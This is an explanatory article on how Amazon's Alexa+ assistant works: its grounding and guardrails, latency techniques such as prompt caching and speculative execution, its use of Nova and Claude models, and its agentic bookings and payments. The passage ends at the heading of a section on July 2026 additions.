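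For news, Amazon has partnered with the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post, Time, Forbes, Business Insider, Politico and USA Today, and with publications from Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox. Amazon said in its February 2025 technical account that more than 200 other outlets supplied information. Customers can add their own material, including product manuals and study guides, according to SiliconANGLE. Tran gave the example of a parent who emails Alexa+ a child's school schedule and later asks when the homework is due.

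Grounding makes the model less likely to invent an answer, but the search can still find the wrong passage and the model can still misread the right one. Giving Alexa+ a personality adds another difficulty. In Tran's example, Alexa+ might answer a baseball question and add a joke about the Yankees, tailored to a user who supports the Red Sox. The model can make up the joke, but it has to take the score from a source. The engineers had to work out how much embellishment to allow and which facts to put in the prompt.

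### Checks before and after the model

According to Kazuya's transcript, the engineers did not trust the model to be safe on its own, so they put safety instructions in the prompt and added separate checks, known as guardrails, on the model's input and output. An input check can stop a harmful request before it reaches the model, and an output check can stop a harmful answer to a request that seemed innocent. Tran did not explain how the checks work or how often they fail.

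Separate checks are useful because a model can overlook an instruction in its prompt. But a check for harmful content wouldn't catch most of the errors described above. For example, a calendar entry about Daisy is harmless, so it would pass the check even if the user wanted a notification.

Alexa+ can ask the user before taking actions that cost money or are hard to undo. In Yoshitake's sample code from 2023, the description of the restaurant reservation command included an instruction for the model to confirm with the user first. Because this is only an instruction to the model, it provides less protection than software that blocks a booking until the user has agreed.

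## How does Alexa+ answer fast enough for conversation?

Alexa+ keeps its pauses short mainly by starting work while the person is still speaking and by giving its language model less to write. According to Kazuya's transcript, Rupanagudi said a spoken assistant has to respond within a second or two because people will not wait longer. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for natural voice conversation at under one second. People answer each other even faster, and *RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical gap of about 0.2 seconds between speakers.

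A chatbot on a screen can fill the wait by showing its answer word by word, but people using a speaker hear nothing until the reply starts. Tran said customers expect the lights to come on practically instantly.

### Why the language model made Alexa slower

The original Alexa only had to match a request against a list, but Alexa+ may run its LLM several times for one request, and each run takes time. Tran recalled that once the engineers had made the new system accurate enough, "everything was so slow".

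Amazon employees worried that this delay, or latency, would make the product fail. In an internal memo from early November 2024, less than four months before the New York event, they wrote that latency "remains a critical issue requiring significant improvements" (Del Rey, 2024, *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*). Testers had rated their satisfaction with the new Alexa at 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5, though that score presumably covered more than speed. Amazon has not solved the problem for everyone. *Alexa+ alla prova* (Moauro, 2026) still called speed the weak point during Italy's early access.

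### Starting before the sentence ends

The engineers began with methods that programmers used long before LLMs. One is to make independent API calls at the same time. If checking a calendar takes 300 ms and finding a free restaurant table takes 400 ms, doing both at once takes 400 ms instead of 700. This works only when neither call needs the other's result. For example, Alexa+ can't text a friend the time of a reservation until it has booked the table.

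Another method, streaming, lets a step start before the previous one finishes. Rupanagudi's request about feeding Daisy began with "let me know". Tran said an opening like "let me know when" is enough for Alexa+ to start looking for a suitable expert, such as reminders, so it doesn't have to wait for the dog's name.

Alexa+ also fetches some information before it is clear whether the request will require it. When it detects the wake word, it looks up the device, the device's time zone and the user's account. When Rupanagudi said "noon", the system could already have had the time zone it needed to interpret the word.

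These methods helped, but Tran said the team quickly exhausted them. The slowest part of the system was the LLM itself.

### Writing takes longer than reading

An LLM works in two phases, which *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, and it can work on many tokens at once because it has them all from the start. In decode, it writes its output one token at a time, because it needs each token before it can generate the next. Tran said that generating an output token took "multiple" orders of magnitude longer (a hundred times or more) than processing an input token, at least in the models Amazon was using.

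Li and colleagues calculate the total delay as:

latency = TTFT + (N − 1) × ITL

TTFT is the time to the first token, N is the number of tokens in the output, and ITL is the time between consecutive tokens. Suppose the first token takes 300 ms and each later one takes 10 ms. A command of 16 tokens is then ready after 450 ms. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning first, the command is ready after 1,450 ms, which is most of the time Alexa+ has to respond.

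Developers call such written-out reasoning chain of thought. It can make a model more accurate and helps engineers find out why a request went wrong, so Amazon's engineers used it during development. They switched it off in the system that customers use. Tran compared leaving it on to running a service with its most detailed logging permanently enabled. Switching it off may reduce accuracy on difficult requests, but Tran did not say by how much.

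A smaller model isn't always faster. Li and colleagues found that in about 27% of cases, lightweight models such as Gemma-2-2b were so wordy that they took longer than larger ones.

### Prompt caching, and why stable text comes first

Much of the prompt stays the same from one request to the next, including the assistant's identity, its general instructions and the descriptions of its tools. With prompt caching, the system saves the model's intermediate calculations for this text and loads them the next time. The model then processes only the new part of the prompt.

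The order of the text in a prompt matters because the calculations for each token depend on every token before it. Putting the current time at the end, rather than the beginning, lets the system reuse the calculations for the rest of the prompt when the minute changes. AWS's *Effectively use prompt caching on Amazon Bedrock* therefore recommends putting instructions and examples first and information about the user last. Alexa+ uses Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, to reach models from several developers.

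AWS demonstrates this with questions about a long web page. After the first question, the service had saved 37,209 tokens of instructions and page text. For the second question, it loaded all of them and processed only 10 new tokens. When a different page replaced the first, it could reuse only the 1,038 tokens of instructions at the beginning and had to process all of the new page.

AWS advertises that caching cuts latency by up to 85%. Lumer and colleagues at PwC measured much smaller gains. They tested four models on web research tasks, with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions and 40 sessions for each model and caching method. The best method for each model cut the time to the first token by 6% to 31% and the cost by 41% to 80%. Caching the whole conversation, including search results, made GPT-4o 8.8% slower, probably because the service spent time saving text it did not reuse. Caching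 also saves nothing on output tokens.

According to Tran, prompt caching was not available when work on Alexa+ began, so the team had to invent it with AWS and the model providers. Bedrock's dates fit this account. AWS published *Amazon Bedrock announces preview of prompt caching* on 4 December 2024 and *Amazon Bedrock announces general availability of prompt caching* on 7 April 2025, a week after the first users got Alexa+.

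The best prompt order for caching can conflict with the best order for accuracy. If engineers move a standing instruction to the end of the prompt, where models give it more weight, the system has to process it again for every request.

### Shorter prompts and fewer runs

Amazon's engineers also shortened the prompts, partly through what Tran called minification. For example, a lamp may have an identifier of several dozen characters because each device needs a unique one. Since a short label is enough to tell the lamps apart, software can replace the identifier with something like "L1" before the prompt reaches the model, then restore the original in the model's command.

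Short labels also help with caching. Two households with one lamp each can both label it "L1", so the identifier no longer makes their prompts different. But different models, and different versions of the same model, divide text into tokens differently, and Tran warned against relying too closely on how one model does it.

The engineers also reworded instructions to make them shorter, sometimes after asking an LLM how to make them clearer. Tran called this instruction tuning, a term that usually means training a model to follow instructions.

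Tran said the most effective change by far was to run the model fewer times, which the engineers did by merging several small APIs into a larger one. If playing a song takes three commands, to find the song, select the speaker and start the music, and the model needs 450 ms to produce each, the model adds 1,350 ms to the delay. A single command that accepts both the song and the speaker reduces this to little more than 450 ms, and ordinary software carries out the three steps. Amazon advises outside companies to accept all the details of a request in one call, which should save time in the same way.

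Amazon also fine-tuned its suppliers' models, using data on what Alexa customers ask for, so that they suited those tasks and ran faster. Tran did not explain why the fine-tuned models were faster. Two likely reasons are that a specialised model needs fewer instructions and that a smaller model may be good enough after fine-tuning.

### Acting on a guess

In speculative execution, Alexa+ sends the same request to two models at once, a small, fast one and a larger one that is slower but more accurate. Alexa+ immediately starts on the API call that the small model picks. If the larger model picks the same call, the work is already under way. Otherwise, Alexa+ discards that work and calls the API that the larger model picked.

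To illustrate how much time this can save, suppose the fast model takes 200 ms and is right 85% of the time, the accurate model takes 700 ms and is always right, and the action takes 400 ms.

| Time since the request | If the fast model is right (85%) | If the fast model is wrong (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Both models start | Both models start |
| 200 ms | The right action starts | The wrong action starts |
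| 600 ms | The action finishes, and Alexa+ holds the result | The wrong action finishes |
| 700 ms | The accurate model confirms the choice, and Alexa+ responds | Alexa+ discards the result and starts the right action |
| 1,100 ms | – | The right action finishes, and Alexa+ responds |

Waiting for the accurate model would take 1,100 ms every time. Running both models takes 760 ms on average (0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × 1,100) and never more than 1,100 ms. Using the fast model alone would take 600 ms, but 15% of the responses would be wrong.

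Amazon pays to run two models on every request. In this example, Alexa+ also starts the wrong action 15% of the time, or three times a day in a household that makes 20 requests a day. Nobody notices if it looks up the weather in the wrong city and discards the answer, but turning on the wrong light may well wake someone in the next room.

Tran therefore said that Alexa+ may start an action early only if a mistake does no harm. The API should have no unintended side effects, or Alexa+ should be able to undo what it did. Tran also mentioned idempotent APIs, where calling twice has the same effect as calling once. This protects against accidental repeats, but it doesn't make a wrong guess harmless. For example, turning on a light is idempotent, but Alexa+ could still turn on the wrong one.

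Alexa+ also can't undo every action. It can turn the light off again, but it can't take back a text message that a friend has read. For a message, it can safely look up the friend's number early, then wait for the accurate model before sending anything. If half of the 400 ms in the example is a lookup and the other half has to wait, the average rises from 760 ms to 930 ms. If nothing can start early, speculative execution saves no time.

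### Tests of early tool calls in other voice agents

Three research groups tested a related idea in 2026, in which a voice agent starts calling tools before the user finishes speaking. The table compares each system with one that waits for the user to finish. The delays are averages, except for the phone assistant's, which are medians.

| Study and task | Delay when waiting | Delay with early calls | Score when waiting | Score with early calls |
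|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooper and colleagues, search questions | 4.5 s | 3.6 s | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Hooper and colleagues, laptop assistant | 7.6 s | 4.4 s | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Jung and colleagues, phone assistant | 5.8 s | 4.6 s | 44.8% | 60.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hesitant speech | 8.1 s | 4.4 s | 63% | 65% |

Hooper and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested an OpenAI voice model on 500 examples of each task. They simulated speech timing and, for the laptop tasks, tool delays. They sorted the tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. The agent could use the first kind early, but it could use the second only after the request was complete and the model had finished revising its plan. This rule is stricter than Tran's, which allows an early change if Alexa+ can undo it.

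Two small models trained to work this way became 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast, but their accuracy fell by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. The quickest averaged 1.1 seconds, just over the one-second limit for natural conversation.

*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on a Samsung phone and starts web searches, but no other tools, before the model asks for them. It was tested on 146 requests in synthetic speech. The score in the table is the F1 score for choosing tools. Starting searches early did not shorten the median delay by itself, because the model still had to decide to search before it could use the results. The delay fell when the system also put the results straight into the prompt and checked for saved results if the model still asked for a search.

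In 24 of the test requests, the speaker changed the request partway through, for example by switching topic or correcting an earlier statement. The assistant started 21 early searches for these requests and used none of them. The unused searches added network traffic but did not change the user's calendar or alarms. *RASSG* (2026) addresses the same problem by working out when to cancel an early call after a correction.

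*Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started a new planning run every half second while the user spoke, with at most two running at a time. A second model then wrote the answer. On average, the first correct tool call began 4.4 seconds before the user stopped speaking. In systems that waited for the user to finish, it began 2.5 to 3.5 seconds afterwards. The table uses the fastest of those systems. A slower one completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 65% for the system with early calls. In 4% of the recordings, the system with early calls made the right calls but based its answer on wrong or outdated results.

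These systems are closer to the streaming that Tran described than to running two models on the same request. Their results suggest that starting work early can save time, and all three papers address what happens when the request changes. But their percentages can't be applied to Alexa+, for which Tran gave no response times. The users in Zhang and colleagues' test often spoke for many seconds, while someone who says "turn off the light" finishes before an early call can save much time.

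### Finding the fastest model that gets it right

Speculative execution uses two models for each request. Amazon also says Alexa+ matches each request with the model that best balances accuracy and speed. Li and colleagues tested how well routing software can make that choice, but they did the work at Amazon, so it is not independent.

Researchers ran seven models on the same questions and measured delays from about 200 ms to more than seven seconds. They then tested 13 methods of routing each question to a model, using nearly 8,000 questions. For 39.6% of questions, the best method chose the fastest model that answered correctly. Using the best choice made by any of the methods on each question would have raised that to 68.0%. The largest model answered 89.1% of questions correctly, but it was the fastest correct choice for only 9.1%.

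The winning method gave up a lot of accuracy for speed, since the model it chose was correct only 54.2% of the time. Saving half a second would help a voice assistant little if the user then had to ask again.

Those results came from routers trained on every model's result for every question. A company running a live service usually sees only the result from the model it chose. When Li and colleagues trained the same method on one randomly chosen model's result per question, the router picked a model that answered correctly 84.6% of the time, but picked the fastest such model only 15.9% of the time. Without comparing models on the same question, it could not learn when a faster one would have been good enough.

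The study covered maths, coding and general chat, and left out closed models such as Claude, which Alexa+ uses. Alexa+ faces a similar routing problem, but with different models and a different mix of requests. In a separate test on tasks with several steps, stronger models often needed fewer steps, which could make them as fast overall as models that generate text faster.

*Mind the Delay* (2026) explains that the delay also depends on how many other requests a model is handling. A router that misjudges the delay can rule out models that would have answered in time or send requests to models that will be late. Amazon could avoid having to choose a model by running all of them on every request and using whichever answer was fastest or most accurate. Tran said this might reduce latency but would take more computing capacity, so Alexa+ uses a combination of methods.

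## Which AI models power Alexa+?

Alexa+ uses Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon has named both since it unveiled the assistant, but it has not disclosed which versions it uses, how it currently divides requests between them or what they cost. Most of the evidence on those points comes from leaked documents and anonymous sources, and some of it conflicts with Amazon's statements.

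### Choosing models through Bedrock

Alexa+ uses both model families through Bedrock. A program sends Bedrock a prompt and the name of a model, and Bedrock returns the model's output. Switching models can be as simple as changing the name, although prompts written for one model may work less well with another.

According to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, Alexa+ sends each request to the "specialized model or AI service" that suits it best. Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice president for Alexa and Echo, called Alexa+ "model agnostic" in VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa*, an article from the time of the New York event. He said Amazon could add any model on Bedrock that did a job better, and that he could not tell which model had produced any given response.

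Neither Rausch nor Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, would name the version of Claude that Amazon had used. Krieger said that Claude 3.0 models would have struggled to use so many tools at once, which suggests that Amazon used a later one. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that week, but this doesn't establish that Alexa+ used it.

Alexa+ may use many more models than the two brand names suggest. The Biggish's *Amazon's $50B OpenAI bet includes Alexa integration, Claude replacement* quotes Rausch as telling CNBC in February 2026 that Alexa+ used "upwards of 70 different models", with most traffic going to Nova. The report is second-hand, but the figure is plausible if it includes versions that Amazon has fine-tuned for particular tasks and small models that each do one simple job, such as telling a music request from a lighting request.

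AWS also sells this kind of routing to other companies. When Amazon unveiled Alexa+, AWS already had a Bedrock feature that sent each prompt to a suitable model. Kelly (2026) reported in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that AWS announced more routing tools in December 2026.

### The first Nova models

Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024. Their technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), covers five. Nova Pro, Lite and Micro produce text, Canvas produces images, and Reel produces six-second videos. Pro and Lite can also take images, documents and video as input, while Micro, the fastest, handles only text.

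Amazon first trained the three text models on material in more than 200 languages, emphasizing 15 of them. It then trained the models on instructions paired with good responses, and finally on data about which responses people preferred. The report describes the training material only in broad categories, such as licensed, proprietary and publicly available data.

The table compares the text models with some of their competitors at the time. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times.

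| Model | Tokens per second | MMLU | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 100 | 85.9% | 46.9% | 92.1% |
| Nova Lite | 157 | 80.5% | 42.0% | 89.7% |
| Nova Micro | 210 | 77.6% | 40.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 89.3% | 58.0% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64 | 80.3% | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 163 | 88.7% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 190 | 78.9% | 45.1% | 91.6% |

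Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Nova Pro by 11 points on the science questions, well beyond the 4.6-point margin of error on each score. Nova Pro's small lead in following instructions is within the margin of error. Small differences between scores should be read with caution, because Amazon measured some scores itself and took others from its rivals' reports, where the test conditions sometimes differed.

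The differences in speed matter more for a voice assistant. Once the first token is ready, Nova Micro needs about 70 ms to finish a command of 16 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs about 260 ms. If Alexa+ runs a model three times for one request, the slower model adds more than half a second. A company with both models therefore has good reason to use the small one for simple requests, such as turning on a lamp, and save the large one for harder requests. But Nova models were not always faster than their competitors. GPT-4o generated tokens faster than Nova Pro and also scored higher on MMLU and GPQA.

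These figures are for the models available around the time Amazon unveiled Alexa+. Amazon has not disclosed whether Alexa+ used these exact versions or fine-tuned ones.

### Nova 2, a retreat and Ergo

Amazon launched the second generation of Nova models in December 2025. It included Nova 2 Lite, which AWS describes as a fast, low-cost reasoning model, and a preview of Nova 2 Omni. Reasoning models generate a chain of thought, which makes users wait longer for a response. Amazon's engineers had switched this off in Alexa+, so how useful Nova 2 Lite would be to the assistant would depend on how often requests were hard enough to justify the wait.

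Nova did not catch up with the best models. Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said its models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year. Six weeks later, Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported that the company no longer prioritized most Nova models. It would keep supporting Nova Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas for existing customers while moving resources to a single new flagship model. Those four do not include Micro, Lite or the speech model Sonic, which are more obviously useful to a voice assistant than a video generator like Reel.

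Amazon announced a new model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only 55 billion of them at a time. This makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Ergo is also open-weight, so companies can download it and run it on their own hardware.

Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. A version called Ergo Turbo reaches up to 2,200 on a new system in which Trainium3 processes the prompt and a second chip generates the output. At that speed, a 40-token spoken reply would finish about 18 ms after its first token. Amazon also plans to use the system for other companies' models, so it could eventually speed up Claude.

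Amazon designed Ergo for coding and complex business tasks, and Fried does not mention Alexa. The system behind Ergo Turbo is still in limited preview. Ergo may become useful to Alexa+, but there is no evidence that the assistant uses it now.

### One model that listens and speaks

Nova Sonic, which Amazon released in April 2025, is the Nova model most clearly connected to Alexa+. GeekWire reported at the time that Amazon was already using components of it in Alexa+.

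Voice assistants have traditionally used three models in a row. The first turns speech into text, an LLM writes a reply, and the third turns the reply into speech. Text leaves out how a person said something, so the LLM receives the same word whether "fine" expresses agreement or annoyance. Nova Sonic is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces sound without separate models for each step, so it can respond to a speaker's tone and pace and tell a hesitation from the end of a sentence. It also writes a transcript, which developers can use to call APIs.

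When Amazon launched Nova Sonic, it published response times measured by the research firm Artificial Analysis. Nova Sonic started to reply an average of 1.09 seconds after a person stopped talking. OpenAI's GPT-4o (Realtime) took 1.18 seconds, and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was slowest at 1.41. Amazon also said that Nova Sonic was nearly 80% cheaper than the OpenAI model.

Nova Sonic's word error rate was 4.2% on recordings in five languages, or about one mistake in every 24 words. Amazon said this was 36.4% lower than the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, which implies that OpenAI's model made about one mistake in every 15 words. Nova Sonic's error rate was 46.7% lower than the OpenAI model's on English recordings of noisy meetings with several speakers, where conditions are probably closer to those in a busy kitchen. But Amazon did not give the rate itself, so Nova Sonic could still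 have misheard many words in those recordings.

In comparisons of short exchanges, Nova Sonic's masculine-sounding American voice practically tied with GPT-4o (Realtime), winning 51.0% of the time, and won 69.7% of the time against Gemini Flash 2.0.

Nova 2 Sonic followed in December 2025. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic*, it can keep talking while its tools work in the background. If someone asks about the weather and then about their task list, the model can take the second question before the forecast arrives. It also added Portuguese and Hindi to the original English, French, Italian, German and Spanish. Japanese was not included, so Alexa+ in Japan must use a later version or other speech models.

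None of these measurements can replace a test of Alexa+ itself. Amazon has not specified which components of Nova Sonic the assistant uses, and the process Rupanagudi and Tran described in December 2025 still started by converting speech to text. That older design has the advantage of letting Amazon send the text to either Nova or Claude. A single model that handles speech recognition, reasoning and speech generation would make it harder to choose a different model for each request.

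### How much work Claude does

Amazon had turned to Claude at least six months before it unveiled Alexa+. In August 2024, Reuters cited five people familiar with the matter who said the new Alexa would run primarily on Claude instead of Amazon's own AI (quoted in MacDailyNews, *After in-house AI effort fails, Amazon to turn to Anthropic’s Claude*, 2024). Early versions using in-house software sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a request and reply, according to another part of the Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac.

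Two days after the New York event, CNBC reported that Claude was handling most of the questions people asked the new Alexa. Amazon called the information "false". A spokesperson said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, "including complex requests", according to NBC Miami, which republished the story. Anthropic declined to comment.

The 70% figure is the most specific one Amazon has given, but it describes February 2025, before early access began, when only testers were using the assistant. It also counts conversations, which vary in length and difficulty. If Nova handled 70 conversations that needed one run each and Claude handled 30 that needed four each, Nova would have 70% of the conversations, but Claude would do 120 of the 190 runs. Amazon's figure could therefore be accurate even if Claude did most of the difficult work. This would not reconcile the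 figure with CNBC's claim about most questions unless Claude's conversations also contained more questions.

Later leaks suggest that Amazon has been trying to use Claude less. Business Insider obtained internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026, and TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarised them in July. They describe a plan to move requests from Claude to Amazon's own models, and to run models less often through caching and more predictable responses. The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) also reported that Amazon was sending more requests to its cheaper models and fewer to Anthropic's. Neither article gives a percentage. The News International also quoted Peter Gostev of Arena AI, who warned that a model with a low price per token can be expensive if it needs several attempts.

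Another summary of Business Insider's reporting, by Shopifreaks (2026), says that Alexa runs partly on an Anthropic Sonnet model but doesn't specify which generation. Sonnet is a line of mid-sized Claude models. The summary also reports that some Amazon leaders thought the Alexa team had overspent on models. One planning document projected more than $100 million in 2026 chip costs for Moonraker, a project to let Alexa complete several actions from one request. That figure covers only one new project, so it can't be used to work out what Amazon spends on Alexa+ as a whole.

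Claude may become more expensive for Amazon. The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) reported in June that Alexa relied heavily on Claude and that a renegotiated contract would charge Amazon by the token from 2027.

Charging by the token makes long prompts costly. Amazon's price for Claude is not public, but at Ergo's prices, for example, of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, a 3,000-token prompt would cost 0.3 cents and a 40-token reply about 0.01 cents. The prompt would account for 96% of the cost, even though most of the delay comes from writing the output. The prompt caching and shorter prompts that Tran described would therefore save Amazon money as well as time.

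### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, and had put in $8 billion by the time it unveiled Alexa+, twice its total in mid-2024. AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud provider in 2023 and its main partner for training models in 2024, according to IT Pro's *Amazon's rumored OpenAI investment points to a "lack of confidence"*. Anthropic is therefore a customer of Amazon as well as a supplier.

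In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon recorded pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion on its $8 billion investment in Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). Amazon therefore benefits when Anthropic grows, even as the Alexa team tries to spend less on Anthropic's models.

In early 2026, Amazon was negotiating a similar relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) reported on 29 January that Amazon might also use OpenAI's models in its products. Gardizy, Perloff and Efrati, in *Amazon Discusses Getting Special Access to OpenAI Tech*, added that OpenAI might assign researchers and engineers to develop customised models for Amazon. One of their sources said these models could improve products such as Alexa. Goldman (2026), in *Hey Alexa—Amazon may be teaming up with OpenAI*, covered the talks the day after the general release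 of Alexa+ and asked whether OpenAI could solve Alexa's long-standing problems.

On 27 February, the companies announced that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI (2026) said the two companies would develop customised models that Amazon's teams could use in "customer-facing applications", alongside Nova and the other models already available to them. Alexa+ fits that description, but the announcement does not name it. It also does not mention replacing Claude, which The Biggish had presented as part of the proposed deal.

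OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, which other companies cannot download, unlike its open-weight models, reached Bedrock two months later. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported on 28 April that GPT-5.4 was available there in preview. This removed a practical obstacle to using the models in Alexa+, since Rausch had said that Alexa+ would draw on the best models on Bedrock. But in June, The Next Web still described Amazon as looking at OpenAI and other alternatives to Claude.

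By late October, Bedrock offered several of OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Alexa team could choose any of these, but being available on Bedrock does not show that Alexa+ uses them. Amazon added Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 in the same period, because Bedrock mainly serves other companies, which want a wide choice of models for their own products.

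## What can Alexa+ do on a user's behalf, and how reliably?

When Amazon released Alexa+ to all US users, it advertised that the assistant could work with other companies to order takeout, book restaurant tables and rides, and schedule services such as home repairs. These are agentic tasks, meaning that they take several steps, most of which Alexa+ does itself. Amazon's announcements don't give success rates for these tasks, but its developer documents explain how they work, which makes it easier to see where they can go wrong.

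### The tasks and the companies behind them

Amazon's release announcement lists the tasks but doesn't name the companies that provide them. Amazon had named many of those companies in February 2025 and announced more in July 2026.

| Task | Companies named in February 2025 | Added or announced by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering takeout | Grubhub | Uber Eats |
| Booking a restaurant table | OpenTable | – |
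| Booking a ride | Uber | Lyft |
| Arranging home repairs | Thumbtack | Taskrabbit |
| Buying event or cinema tickets | Ticketmaster | Atom Tickets, Fandango |
| Booking a salon appointment | Vagaro | – |
| Booking travel | – | Priceline, Viator, Virgin Atlantic, Greyhound and others |

In July, all the companies in the last column except Uber Eats had only plans. Lyft, Priceline and the other travel companies were due to start building later in the year, so customers could not use Alexa+ to get a Lyft this way that summer.

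It is less clear how much of the home repair feature worked at the release. Amazon included it in the February list, and Alexa+ can suggest finding someone on Thumbtack when a customer mentions a problem with a washing machine. But in July Amazon was still promising the version from the New York event, in which Alexa+ uses Thumbtack's website by itself. In February, Alexa+ could probably arrange repairs through Thumbtack's API but not yet through its website.

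Alexa+ can also buy things from Amazon. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who sets a price alert for a laptop in the Amazon app, hears from an Echo when the price drops, and tells Alexa to buy it. Amazon runs both the assistant and the store, so this should be one of the easier purchases to get right. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes ads launched in June 2026 that let people order from another company inside the ad.

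### Two ways to reach another company

Alexa+ can call a company's API or operate its website as a person would. Amazon added the second method because some companies have no API, and others have one that doesn't cover everything a customer might want to do.

When Alexa+ uses a partner company's API, the partner does most of the preparation. It has to offer a command for each step, such as finding a free table and reserving it, and match these commands to the ones Amazon has defined for that type of business. If the task involves a customer's account, the partner also has to support account linking, which lets the customer log in, usually once and on a phone, and give Alexa+ permission to use the account.

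The API replies in a fixed format, so Alexa+ receives either a booking number or an error and doesn't have to work out what happened. If a call fails because the customer's login has expired or someone else has just taken the table, Alexa+ can tell the customer or suggest another time. A call can also fail because the company never built the command. If a restaurant's API has no field for requesting a high chair, Alexa+ can't request one. The worst errors produce no error message, such as when Alexa+ books the wrong branch of a restaurant and the API confirms the booking as usual.

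To use a website, an AI model has to look at the page, decide what to click or type, and check the result, repeating this until the task is complete. Amazon has a model for this called Nova Act. Website owners don't have to build anything, so in principle Alexa+ could work with far more companies this way than through APIs.

But the model has to cope with pages designed for people. A redesign can move a button, a pop-up offer can cover it, or the site can ask visitors to prove that they are human. If the page freezes after the model clicks "Confirm", it may be unclear whether the booking went through, and trying again could book a second plumber. Using a website is also slow because the model has to run again for every page, so in Amazon's Thumbtack example, Alexa+ works in the background and reports back when it has finished.

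The owner of a website can also decide to keep AI agents out, as Amazon has done with its own store.

### A dinner booking, step by step

Suppose a customer says, "Alexa, book us a table at Rosa's on Friday." The restaurant is invented, but the steps follow Amazon's developer documentation.

The request leaves out the time and the number of people. Alexa+ first looks for these in the conversation and, if it can't find them, asks. The customer says four people at half past seven. Alexa+ then queries the restaurant's booking service for free tables. If half past seven is full, a well-designed service returns the nearest free times, and Alexa+ can offer seven o'clock or a quarter past eight.

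Alexa+ should repeat the details of a restaurant reservation and ask whether they are right before booking it. Amazon's 2023 sample code for such bookings included an instruction for the model to do this. This check is the customer's best chance to catch a mistake, such as a booking for this Friday instead of next Friday.

Many restaurants don't charge for a reservation, so the process would end there. But suppose Rosa's asks for a card and charges $25 a person if nobody turns up. Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+* describes two possible sources for the card.

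One way Alexa+ can pay for a booking is through the customer's existing account with the booking service. Once the accounts are linked, the service sends Alexa+ a short description of each saved card, such as its brand and last four digits, but not the full number. The customer picks a card, Alexa+ passes that choice back, and the service charges the card using the details in its own records.

The other is the customer's Amazon wallet, the set of cards saved in their Amazon account. The customer has to scan a QR code or respond to a notification in the Alexa app to let the booking service use the wallet. Alexa+ then presents the default card and, when the customer accepts it, creates a code called a ChargePermissionId. This lets the service charge that card through Amazon Pay, Amazon's payment system for other companies' shops. The service can keep this permission for later, so Rosa's could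 take the $100 on Saturday if the table stayed empty. A plumber could likewise charge after finishing a repair.

Companies that don't want to use Amazon Pay can get a token that stands in for the card number from a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The token comes with a security code that works only once. Amazon encrypts both so that only the company can read them. The company has to meet the card industry's security rules because it handles the decrypted token itself.

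### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose Alexa+ books a table for the wrong Friday, the customer says yes without listening closely, and the restaurant charges $100 when nobody turns up. Amazon says it "does not initiate the charge and is not the merchant of record" for purchases made through Alexa+. The merchant of record is the business that the bank treats as the seller, and it normally handles refunds and disputed payments. The customer would therefore have to ask the restaurant or the booking service for the money back.

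The restaurant received a valid booking, kept a table free and followed its usual policy. It might refund the money out of goodwill, but otherwise the customer would probably pay for Alexa's mistake. The document is for developers and does not cover what Amazon owes the customer, so Amazon might still compensate people in some cases.

The harm from a mistake by Alexa+ depends on the task. A customer who notices an error in a free table reservation can cancel it in a few seconds. A pizza sent to a previous address is harder to fix because the kitchen has already made it. A non-refundable flight on the wrong date could cost hundreds of dollars, so Alexa+ should confirm the details of such a purchase more carefully than those of a table reservation.

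### What Amazon added in July 2026

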